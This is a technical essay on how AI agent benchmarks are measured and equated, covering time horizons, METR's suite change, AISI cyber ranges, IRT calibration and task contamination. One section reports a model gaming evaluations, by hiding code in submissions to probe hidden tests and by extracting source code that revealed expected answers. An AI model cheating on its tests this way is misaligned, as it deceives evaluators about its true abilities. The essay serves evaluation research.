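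METR's curve and the Weibull curve are much harder to tell apart. Hamilton compared them on 14 models, and each fitted better on seven. In METR's 2026 test on held-out task families, the logistic curve with a common slope came first, but the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits did similarly well. METR doesn't list a plain half-life curve among the alternatives it tried, so it didn't directly evaluate Ord's original model in that test. The choice between METR's curve and the Weibull matters little for a form whose tasks lie near the agent's horizon, but it matters a great deal for very easy tasks, where the Weibull curve predicts a much higher rate of occasional failures. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart on such easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks.

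A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a shape parameter below 1, as Ord pointed out in his original paper, so such a value doesn't show that agents grow more reliable as they work. The data record whether an agent passed tasks of various lengths, not when it failed. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 120 minutes on the rest. It completes 48% of one-hour tasks. A single half-life chosen to match that figure predicts 5% at four hours, but the mixture gives 13%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier half. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with task length, even though it is constant within each task.

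GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours favour the mixture explanation. In six runs per task, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on about another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, each of those fractions would be about one in 64. Most of its failures therefore come from particular tasks rather than from slips that could happen at any step of any task, and counting steps wouldn't have identified those tasks in advance.

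### "The Last Ones"

An evaluation that logs each agent's progress within a task gives better evidence about steps than a list of passes and failures. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines with 32 steps in sequence, for this purpose. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. That is an average of 37.5 minutes per step. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Agents can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

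Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps in April 2026, in three of ten runs. GPT-5.5 followed with two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate between 11% and 60%, so luck may account for some of Mythos Preview's improvement. A real improvement is more likely because the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

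The average number of steps completed can be used to check the assumptions behind p = r^n. If every step has the same chance *r* of success and the first failure ends the run, an agent completes r(1 − r^32)/(1 − r) steps on average. Mythos Preview's April average of 22 steps implies that *r* is 97.6%. Its chance of completing all 32 steps would then be 0.976^32, or 46%, so it should have finished between four and five of its ten runs. The last column below repeats this calculation for other models.

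| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | Completions implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading US models (July) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | About 80% |

In every row, the agents finished less often than the average implies. (For the last row, this assumes that UK AISI and CAISI's average refers to the two models with six and seven completions.) No single row is convincing, but together they suggest that some of the later steps are harder than the early ones. The token limit could also produce this pattern, because agents can retry a failed step until their tokens run out, and they have the fewest left when they reach the last steps. The gains AISI found from larger budgets suggest that at least the assumption that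 agents can't recover from failures is wrong here.

Step counts can distinguish between agents that have the same pass-or-fail score. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had any completions, but Opus got five steps further on average. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept level with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. Its efficiency on the early steps did not predict the stall. AISI cautions that these records can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a plan for that long. Starting the agent just after the step where it stalled would help to separate these explanations. If it then progressed quickly, that step was probably the obstacle.

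An obstacle like this can also prevent evaluators from measuring an agent's ability on later steps. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which AISI designed around industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so AISI could conclude little about its skill with industrial equipment.

For a replacement form, the position of a hard step matters as well as its difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts two 32-step tasks, each with 31 steps it has a 98% chance of passing and one it has a 30% chance of passing, and a failure ends the run. The agent finishes 16% of runs on either task. It completes about ten steps on average if the hard step is fifth, and about 21 if it is 28th. An evaluator who compared average progress would see a large difference in performance between the two tasks, even though the agent is equally likely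 to finish either.

Some tasks have no planned steps to count. Zero Energy, a later and harder range, has stronger security and no planted route, and agents found attack paths that its builders had not intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. One could count the steps in the routes these agents took, but another agent might find a shorter route.

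## Why varied tasks resist equating

Exam boards measure the difference in difficulty between two forms of a test, even when their questions look alike, and adjust the scores for it. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, call this essential for any testing programme that continually produces new editions whose scores must keep the same meaning. The usual methods suit exams with many short questions and many candidates. They are much harder to apply to a form of 20 varied agentic tasks attempted by a handful of models.

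The simplest equating formula matches the average and the spread of scores on the two forms:

equated score = old average + (old spread / new spread) × (new score − new average)

Suppose a group of agents averages 40% on the old form with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 30% on the new form with a standard deviation of 15. The agent from the opening example scored 50% on the known tasks and 35% on the fresh ones. Its 35% converts to 40 + (20/15) × 5, or about 47% on the old form, so only about three points of the 15-point drop are left to explain. Anyone can do this arithmetic for any two sets of tasks, but the 47% is only meaningful if the forms and the agents meet demanding conditions.

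### The conditions

Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements that must hold before anyone can use scores from two forms interchangeably:

- **Same construct.** Both forms measure the same ability.
- **Same conditions.** Instructions, timing, aids and scoring are the same.
- **Equal and high reliability.** Both forms measure precisely, and to the same degree.
- **Equity.** A test taker of any given ability has no reason to prefer one form.
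- **Population invariance.** The conversion comes out the same whichever group of test takers supplies the data.
- **Symmetry.** Converting a score to the other form and back returns the original score.

Most small agentic forms fall far short of several of these. Moses describes them as aspirations that real exams are unlikely to meet perfectly, so it would be unfair to dismiss an agentic form for falling slightly short.

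Symmetry is the exception, because it depends only on the formula. Unlike the formula above, a regression isn't symmetric. If scores on the two forms correlate at 0.8, a regression predicts an old-form score of 45.3% from the agent's 35% on the new form, but the reverse regression predicts a new-form score of 33.2% from that 45.3%, not the original 35%. Predicting difficulty from human time also uses regression, so it can help a builder choose tasks but can't make the scores interchangeable.

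Exam developers build two forms of an exam to the same content and statistical specifications so that both measure the same construct. Agentic benchmarks seldom have such a specification, and the way people write tasks makes the forms differ in difficulty. One of the time-horizon study's main authors writes for METR that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. A replacement form written two years after the original is therefore aimed at stronger models. Its one-hour tasks will tend to be ones that those models still fail, so they will tend to be harder than the original one-hour tasks.

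The scaffold, the token budget and the number of runs are conditions of measurement that an evaluator can hold constant. But Moses also includes conditions the developer can't control, such as how test takers prepared. Training on the old tasks prepares an agent for only one form, which is another reason not to base the conversion on the suspected agent's own scores.

The reliability of an agent's score depends heavily on the number of runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 20 tasks, luck alone gives its score a standard deviation of 11 percentage points with one run per task and just under five with six. A published score from single attempts on the old form is therefore less precise than a six-run score on the new one, even if the tasks are perfectly matched.

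Equity can fail even when two forms have the same average human time. Suppose one form has 20 tasks that each take people an hour, and another has ten tasks that take 7.5 minutes and ten that take eight hours. Both have a geometric mean of 60 minutes. At a slope of 0.6, three agents would score as follows.

| Agent's horizon | All tasks take an hour | Half take 7.5 minutes, half take eight hours |
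|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23% | 35% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 65% |

The mixed form would favor the weakest agent and disadvantage the strongest. A conversion could turn the 65% into 77% and the 35% into 23%, but it would also multiply the random errors in the mixed form's scores by about 1.75. Matching the whole distribution of times, not only the average, avoids this particular problem.

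Population invariance is where agentic forms have the most trouble. von Davier and Liu (2006), in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, collect studies from five exam programmes that compute the conversion separately for subgroups, such as men and women, and compare each result with the conversion for everyone. The usual measure is:

RMSD = √( Σ weight × (subgroup's converted score − overall converted score)² ) / spread of old-form scores

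Suppose the 35% converts to 47% using all available agents, to 52% using only one developer's models and to 42% using only another's. With equal weights, the RMSD is 5/20, or 0.25. An evaluator who used the wrong developer's models would misplace the agent by five points. An exam board can draw large samples from a population of candidates, but the evaluator has perhaps a dozen models, several of them successive versions from the same company.

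Even successful equating corrects only part of the difference between two test forms. Moses explains that it adjusts for the fixed difference in difficulty but not for interactions between particular test takers and particular items. These interactions tend to average out on an exam with many short questions, but the correlation of only 0.38 between different models' excess success suggests that they are large among models. They matter more when there are fewer tasks to average over.

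### The gap between two matched forms of 20 tasks

A builder can estimate how far apart an uncontaminated agent would score on two carefully matched forms. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Each form has 20 unrelated tasks, all labeled with the agent's own horizon, so that it should score about 50% on both.
- Every label is an expert's estimate. Its error has a standard deviation of 1.05 in the natural logarithm of the time, which is METR's figure for such estimates, and errors on different tasks are independent.
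- The slope is 0.6 per doubling, or 0.87 per natural-log unit.
- Residual difficulty has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. (A logit is the unit inside the sigmoid formula: the natural logarithm of the odds of success.) Nobody has measured this value, and I chose it as a moderate one.
- The evaluator runs each task often enough for luck within a task to average out.

The label errors contribute a spread of 1.05 × 0.87, or 0.91 logits. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total spread is √(0.91² + 1.5²), or 1.75 logits. About two thirds of the tasks would have true success rates between 15% and 85%, although all are labeled 50%. The standard deviation of the true success rates would be 29 percentage points.

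Averaging over 20 tasks divides this by √20, which gives 6.6 points for one form. The gap between two forms includes the error of both, so its standard deviation is 6.6 × √2, or about 9 points. With no contamination, the gap would lie within about 18 points either way in 95% of cases.

The opening example's drop of 15 points is inside that range. Two matched forms would differ by at least 15 points in either direction about 11% of the time. The builder would need around 60 tasks per form to have an 80% chance of detecting a real inflation of 15 points. Narrowing the range to five points either way would take roughly 270 tasks per form, more than the 228 in METR's current suite.

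The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Standard deviation of the gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 points | ±18 |
| Human times known exactly | 9 points | ±17 |
| No residual difficulty | 6 points | ±12 |
| Six runs per task | 11 points | ±21 |
| One run per task | 16 points | ±31 |
| Five families of four tasks, each worth two unrelated tasks | 13 points | ±26 |
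| Success rates distributed like GPT-5's | 13 points | ±25 |
| 270 tasks per form | 2.5 points | ±5 |

Perfect timing data would narrow the range by only a point or two, because most of the spread comes from difficulty that human time doesn't capture. This is a strong argument against spending a replacement's whole budget on timing people, although the calculation leaves out the damage from poor labels that all err in the same direction.

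The row for families uses METR's weighting. If a builder saves money by writing variations on five ideas, the resulting form is barely better than one with ten separate tasks.

The GPT-5 row replaces the assumed 1.5 logits with METR's reported results for that model on tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, never passed another third and sometimes passed the rest. Counting these thirds as 100%, 0% and 50% gives a standard deviation of 41 points per task instead of 29, so the form would need about 510 tasks instead of 270 for a range of five points. METR describes the thirds only roughly, and one model on one band of tasks is weak evidence, but the result suggests that 1.5 logits is too low. The slope is probably too shallow as well, because METR fitted it to tasks with noisy labels and uneven difficulty, both of which flatten a curve. Label errors therefore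 probably amount to more than 0.91 logits.

Real forms contain easy and hard tasks as well as tasks at the agent's horizon, and the gap is smaller on the easy and hard ones. For example, two sets of trivial tasks will both yield scores of about 100%. But trivial tasks also can't show much inflation, because a score near 100% has little room to rise.

### METR's change of suite

METR has since made a change much like replacing a form, and published the results. In January 2026 it moved from Time Horizon 1.0, with 170 tasks, to Time Horizon 1.1, with 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both. If all the changed tasks came from the old suite, 102 tasks stayed unchanged, a little under half of the new suite.

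This was an easy test of equating. The same organisation ran both versions, and the added tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks. METR changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or agents could easily exploit them. The time-horizon method already adjusts for human time, so adding longer tasks shouldn't by itself change a model's horizon.

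METR lists estimates from both versions for seven models. The last column gives each model's predicted success rate on tasks as long as its old horizon, calculated from its new horizon with a slope of 0.6. Under the old version, that rate was 50% for every model.

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change | Expected success at the old horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | 32% |
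| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% | 53% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | 52% |

The oldest models' horizons fell on the new suite, while newer models' horizons rose. If the new tasks were uniformly harder or easier for their length, every horizon would have changed by about the same percentage. An evaluator who had estimated the conversion from the two versions of GPT-4 would have multiplied old horizons by about 0.52 and predicted 72 minutes for GPT-5 on the new suite, but METR measured 214 minutes.

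A more flexible conversion, the straight line that best fits the seven pairs on a logarithmic scale, does better. Its slope is 1.26, so each doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the new one. But GPT-5's new horizon is still 24% above the line and Claude Opus 4.5's is 27% below it. Seven models are too few to tell whether these deviations are noise or real differences in which tasks suit which model.

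The stretch also changes the apparent speed of progress. The horizon's doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. METR notes that 131 is inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but adds that the interval was meant to cover an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially. That makes a result so near the edge more surprising than it looks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models instead of rerunning them, which anchored that trend.

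METR thinks the likely explanation is that the new tasks come from a "slightly different distribution of difficulty", which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts a slight change in the quantity being measured. Accepting that change is sensible for tracking progress over years, but an evaluator checking for contamination must rule it out.

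### How much was due to the new software?

At the same time, METR switched its evaluation infrastructure from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, which AISI developed. It checked the effect by running some models on the same tasks in both systems. For three models, METR gives horizons for every combination of tasks and system.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
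|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

For o3, the new tasks lengthened the horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect shortened it by 17% on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. For GPT-4o, changing the tasks had about the same effect as changing the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed in any combination, so a builder who had tested only that model would have concluded that the suites were interchangeable.

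METR judges that the software explains a relatively small share of the overall changes, and its result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 supports this. METR ran it on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model was withdrawn, so the software can't have caused the 35% fall in that model's horizon. METR doesn't give separate figures for GPT-5, whose horizon rose most.

The comparison also shows how much results can vary by chance when the tasks stay the same. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, 34% longer. METR compared each model's task scores in the two systems and found a statistically significant difference for GPT-4o and o3, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its longer horizon in Inspect could reflect which runs happened to succeed.

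### A few tasks near the horizon

A suite of 170 or 228 tasks is much larger than a form of 20, but the tasks far below a model's horizon provide little information about where the horizon lies, because the model passes nearly all of them. At a slope of 0.6, a task five doublings shorter than the horizon has an expected success rate of 95%, which would rise only to 97% for a model twice as capable.

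During 2025, the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, a range in which METR's first suite had just 14 tasks. Under the assumptions above, scores on two forms of 14 tasks would differ by up to 22 points in 95% of cases. Replacing one task that a model always passed with one it always failed would have lowered the model's score in that range by seven points.

The same thing happened at longer times with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40% when METR left out the 34 public tasks. These include all five RE-Bench problems, which make up about a sixth of the 31 tasks labeled eight hours or longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved one of the five on every attempt. On the other four, METR found that the average success rate rose from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 97% for Opus 4.6.

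Most other models' horizons barely changed, so a conversion based on them would have explained almost none of the fall. Equating doesn't remove this kind of interaction between test taker and item. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. That makes it more plausible that the model really is good at optimisation problems, though a model can benefit from training on a task without being able to recite it.

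Excluding the public tasks affects more models at the 80% level, where METR reports that many recent models have somewhat shorter horizons on the private tasks alone. Exposure to the public tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a few public tasks that are easy for their length, and 34 tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### When scoring rules decide the result

Agents can also pass a task in a way its author did not intend. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of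 scaffold.

The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how the evaluator scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

At a slope of 0.6, the expected success rate on a 16-hour task would be 43%, 78% or at least 92%, depending on which of the three horizons is used. METR regards none of them as a robust measurement. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative, although it seems the most neutral choice. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

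Two forms can easily differ in how many chances they give an agent to cheat. Suppose an agent honestly solves half the tasks on each form. On the old form, another four of the 20 tasks have flaws that let the agent pass without solving them. The builder of the new form removed all such flaws, so the agent scores 70% on the old form and 50% on the new one. A reader who knew only the scores might blame contamination, though the agent had never seen either form. The forms would still match on human completion time, because the people whose times were recorded solved the tasks honestly.

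Marking cheating runs as failures makes the two forms comparable again only if the detection works equally well on both. METR believes that cheating also depends on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so even a harmless rewording could change how often an agent tries to cheat.

### Errors that models share

The best counterargument is that much of the error is common to every model, so it affects comparisons between models less than it affects their scores.

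METR's two suites support this. The seven models were in the same order on both, although individual horizons changed by as much as 57%. The gaps between models were less stable. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one, and a clear gap between the two versions of GPT-4 nearly disappeared. Opus 4.5's original estimate of four hours and 49 minutes had a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. A METR author discussing that interval says error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller", and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

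A contamination check can use shared error by giving both forms to a second agent that has not seen the old tasks. If the suspected agent scores 15 points lower on the new form and the clean agent scores 14 points lower, the new form is probably harder. If only the suspected agent's score drops, contamination is more likely.

How much this helps depends on how much of the error the two agents share. Errors in the time labels affect both equally. For residual difficulty, the correlation of 0.38 suggests that a little over a third is shared, though random variation between runs probably makes that figure too low. Under the earlier assumptions, about 55% of the total error variance is then common to both agents. Subtracting the clean agent's gap removes this shared error but adds the error specific to that agent, so the 95% range narrows only from ±18 points to ±17. Averaging five clean agents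 would narrow it to about ±13, but with forms of 20 tasks, adding more agents could not bring it below ±12. Calibrating tasks on reference models relies on the same idea, so it still needs reasonably large forms.

The clean agents must also have similar ability to the suspected one. GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes, should solve roughly 9% of one-hour tasks. If the new tasks are harder by the equivalent of doubling the human completion time, its score falls to about 5%. The same increase in difficulty lowers the score of an agent with a one-hour horizon by 15 percentage points. An evaluator who relies on the weaker model could therefore conclude that the new tasks are equally hard and wrongly attribute the stronger agent's drop to contamination.

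Evaluators may struggle to find an agent of similar ability that has not trained on the old tasks, since those tasks were usually already public when the strongest models were trained. If all the available models have trained on them, all will do worse on the new form. Subtracting the average drop would then remove the effect of contamination along with the difference in difficulty, and the evaluator could detect only that one model's score was more inflated than the others'.

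Clean agents also can't show whether a model like Claude Opus 4.6 stood out because of exposure or a talent for optimisation. New private optimisation problems would help, because if Opus 4.6 did equally well on those, exposure to the public ones would no longer be needed to explain its score.

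## Calibrating replacement tasks on model results

Human times, competition records and step counts all miss much of what makes a task hard for an agent. A builder can capture more of it by running several reference models on the old and new tasks and estimating difficulty from their successes and failures. This will probably cost less than timing people. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $3.26 per task for agents on SWE-bench Verified. At that price, five reference models could attempt 90 tasks twice each for about $2,900, a small fraction of what METR spent on human baselines. The main drawback is that the reference models may have trained on the old tasks.

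### Placing a new task on the old scale

The simplest form of IRT has one parameter per task:

p = sigmoid( θ − b )

This is the formula that Liu and colleagues fitted, but without the discrimination parameter, because a builder with a handful of models won't have enough results to estimate it. Ability (θ) and difficulty (b) are both in logits, and a model succeeds about 73% of the time on a task whose difficulty is one logit below its ability. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the builder has to choose a zero point, such as the average difficulty of the old tasks.

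Suppose three reference models have abilities of −1, 0.5 and 2, judging by their results on the old tasks. Each attempts a new task ten times.

| Reference model | Ability | Actual successes | Expected at difficulty 0 | Expected at difficulty 0.5 | Expected at difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
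| Total | | 15 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 12.3 |

The best estimate of the difficulty is 0.5 logits, the value at which the expected total equals the actual total. If every new task were half a logit harder than the old ones, an agent that scored 50% on the old form should score about 38% on the new one. Difficulty would then account for 12 points of the 15-point drop in the opening example, leaving three for contamination to explain.

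With 30 runs, the estimate has a standard error of 0.43 logits. At a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of human time, 80% of such estimates would fall within a factor of 1.9 of the true difficulty, expressed as human time, compared with a factor of 2.7 for a single timed attempt. The estimate also includes difficulty that human time misses, at least to the extent that it affects both the reference models and the agent under suspicion.

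If all 30 runs fail, the evaluator learns only that the difficulty is probably above 3.4, and the task may be impossible. The estimate also depends only on the total number of successes. If model A had succeeded eight times and model C once, the estimate would still be 0.5, although no single difficulty could plausibly produce that pattern. This pattern suggests a defect in the task, or a difference between the models that one ability score can't represent.

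### How stable is a task's difficulty?

An agent that attempts the same task repeatedly usually gets the same result. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents in four combinations of model and scaffold. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task, was between 0.71 and 0.82. For an agent that solves half of all tasks, a value of 0.8 means that two attempts at the same task have the same outcome 90% of the time.

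*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* reports a similar pattern for one agent on 45,769 repair tasks, averaging 4.8 runs per task. The agent succeeded every time on 49.8% of the tasks, failed every time on 32.5%, and had mixed results on the other 17.7%.

This affects how a builder should spend a budget for reference runs. At an intraclass correlation of 0.8, ten runs on one task give about as much information on an agent's overall success rate as 1.2 runs on separate tasks. Extra runs also help less in estimating a single task's difficulty than the worked example suggests. Typically, the weaker models always fail and the stronger ones always succeed, so the difficulty lies somewhere between the abilities of the strongest model that fails and the weakest that succeeds. Adding a model whose ability falls in that gap narrows the estimate more than rerunning the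 same models.

Difficulty is less stable when the scaffold changes. Srinivasan and colleagues compared Qwen3.5's results on 7,102 tasks it had attempted in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. The rank correlation between scaffolds for per-task success rates was only 0.67. Part of the disagreement is luck, since each task had only about two runs per scaffold. A standard correction for this noise raises the correlation to about 0.79, which still leaves about 40% of the variation in difficulty under one scaffold unexplained by difficulty under the other.

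The average success rate was 47% with SWE-agent and 33% with OpenHands. An evaluator who ran the old form in SWE-agent and the new one in OpenHands would see a 14-point drop even if there were no contamination or change in difficulty.

A constant difference of this kind is easy to include in IRT. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into one number for the model and one for the scaffold:

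p = sigmoid( θ of the model + θ of the scaffold − b )

The test used combinations of model and scaffold that were new to the formula, although it had results for each model and each scaffold separately. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The formula reached 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 0.95 of an IRT model fitted to all the results. However, using each task's average success rate as the prediction for every agent gives 0.85.

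This is consistent with the correlation of 0.67 because most tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent, so a formula can rank outcomes well and still misjudge the tasks in between. The predicted abilities are also too rough for a contamination check. Predictions made before any runs were off by 0.79 logits on average for 30 test agents on SWE-bench Verified, enough to move an expected score from 50% to 69%. Ge and colleagues caution that the scaffold's effect may become less uniform as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

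Ndzomga found that a subset of tasks predicts the ranking of agents much better than it predicts their scores. Across eight benchmarks, the rankings from the best subsets kept a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full results. The R² of their score predictions fell from 0.90 when only one agent was left out to 0.65 when a whole scaffold was left out. The change of scaffold can't fully explain this drop, because R² fell further, to 0.54, when a random fifth of the agents was left out. Most of the benchmarks had fewer than 40 agents, which makes such tests unstable. Because a contamination check depends on scores, the reference models should run in the same scaffold as the suspected agent, on both forms.

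### Predicting difficulty before any run

Even a few thousand dollars of reference runs may be too much for a builder who wants to screen hundreds of task ideas. Three papers from 2026 describe attempts to predict difficulty from the task itself.

Ge and colleagues used four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, a set of software optimisation tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rate each task on 15 features, such as how complex the fix is and how easy it is to check. They also turned the task text and reference solution into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then used a regression to predict each task's IRT difficulty from these features. On tasks not used to fit the regression, the AUC was between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that ignores the task and predicts each agent's average success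 rate.

Basing the ratings on the repository, tests and solution as well as the problem statement raised the regression's AUC on GSO from 0.71 to 0.77. A builder has all of these before release, so can use them in practice. When the benchmark was held out entirely, the regression's best AUC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO. IRT with access to the actual results reached 0.91 on both.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) objects to the use of AUC here. A strong agent's runs succeed more often than a weak agent's, so a predictor can rank outcomes fairly well without any information about the tasks. In their data, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.72, and giving each task its benchmark's average produced 0.81. The objection is sound, but Ge and colleagues report a baseline of this kind. Their task features raise its AUC by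 0.06 to 0.12 on familiar benchmarks. That gain is a better measure of the features' value than the headline figures.

Krsteski and Meyer assembled data on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, web navigation, office work and hacking. A language model wrote out its reasoning about each task, and five smaller models scored how predictable that text was, on the theory that harder tasks produce more uncertainty. A regression combined these scores with embeddings, text structure and information about the benchmark. Its predictions had a rank correlation with IRT difficulty of 0.40 for new tasks from familiar benchmarks and 0.23 for tasks from unseen benchmarks. In a similar test, the regression identified the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time if the benchmark was familiar and 60% if it was not, compared with 50% for guessing.

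They also compared IRT difficulty with human time on 1,676 tasks. Times predicted from difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the recorded times. Liu and colleagues' R² on METR's tasks corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. METR's tasks cover an unusually wide range of times, which probably explains part of the difference.

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* has much more data but only one agent, Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands. It uses 54 features that don't require a language model to compute, such as the number of separate edits in the reference patch, the size of the repository and the number of pronouns per sentence in the issue. These features predicted whether the agent would ever solve a task with an AUC of 0.86, and they explained 41% of the variation in success rates. Because there is only one agent, differences in ability between agents can't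 inflate the AUC. The number of deleted lines, the number of separate edits and the distance between them mattered most. The wording of the issue alone explained only 2.5% of the variation.

Those figures may overstate how well the predictor would work on new repositories. The test set was a random fifth of the tasks, and there were about 29 tasks per repository, so most test tasks came from repositories that were also in the training data. Features of the repository alone gave an AUC of 0.84, although they can hardly distinguish one task from another in the same repository. The predictor may therefore have partly learned which repositories suit this agent. Srinivasan and colleagues used separate repositories for training and testing, and got an AUC of only about 0.56 from simple counts of features in the issue text. The comparison is loose because they used far fewer features. Testing the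 original predictor on unseen repositories would settle the question.

| Source | Data | New tasks, familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Four coding benchmarks | AUC 0.76 to 0.84 | AUC 0.70 and 0.74 |
| Krsteski and Meyer | 5,230 tasks, 17 benchmarks | Rank correlation 0.40 | Rank correlation 0.23 |
| *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* | 45,769 repair tasks, one agent | AUC 0.86, R² 0.41 | – |

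Running the agent is far more informative than any of these predictors. Srinivasan and colleagues used an agent's success rate on half of its attempts at a task to predict the other half, with an AUC of 0.97. Predictions from task features are good enough to sort candidates into rough bands before the reference runs. They are weakest on unseen benchmarks, so a builder needs results from some tasks of the same kind to train the predictor.

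### If the reference models saw the old tasks

Estimating difficulty from model results can be circular. Suppose exposure to the old tasks raises a model's success rate on them from 50% to 65%, and every reference model has had that exposure. The new tasks are equally hard, and the reference models score 50% on them. IRT does not model exposure, so it estimates that the new tasks are 0.62 logits harder. As Krsteski and Meyer note, a fitted difficulty can reflect familiarity along with everything else that affects success.

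A builder who trusts this result would reject the new tasks as too hard and look for ones on which the reference models score 65%, even though those tasks are easier than the old ones.

| Agent | Old form | New form, equally hard | New form, matched on exposed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the old tasks | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Not exposed | 50% | 50% | 65% |

The form in the last column makes the exposed agent look unexposed, and it makes the unexposed agent look as if it had trained on the new tasks. Adjusting the scores afterwards instead of choosing easier tasks produces the same error. So do predictors based on task features if they were trained on results from exposed models, because their predictions reflect the inflated success rates.

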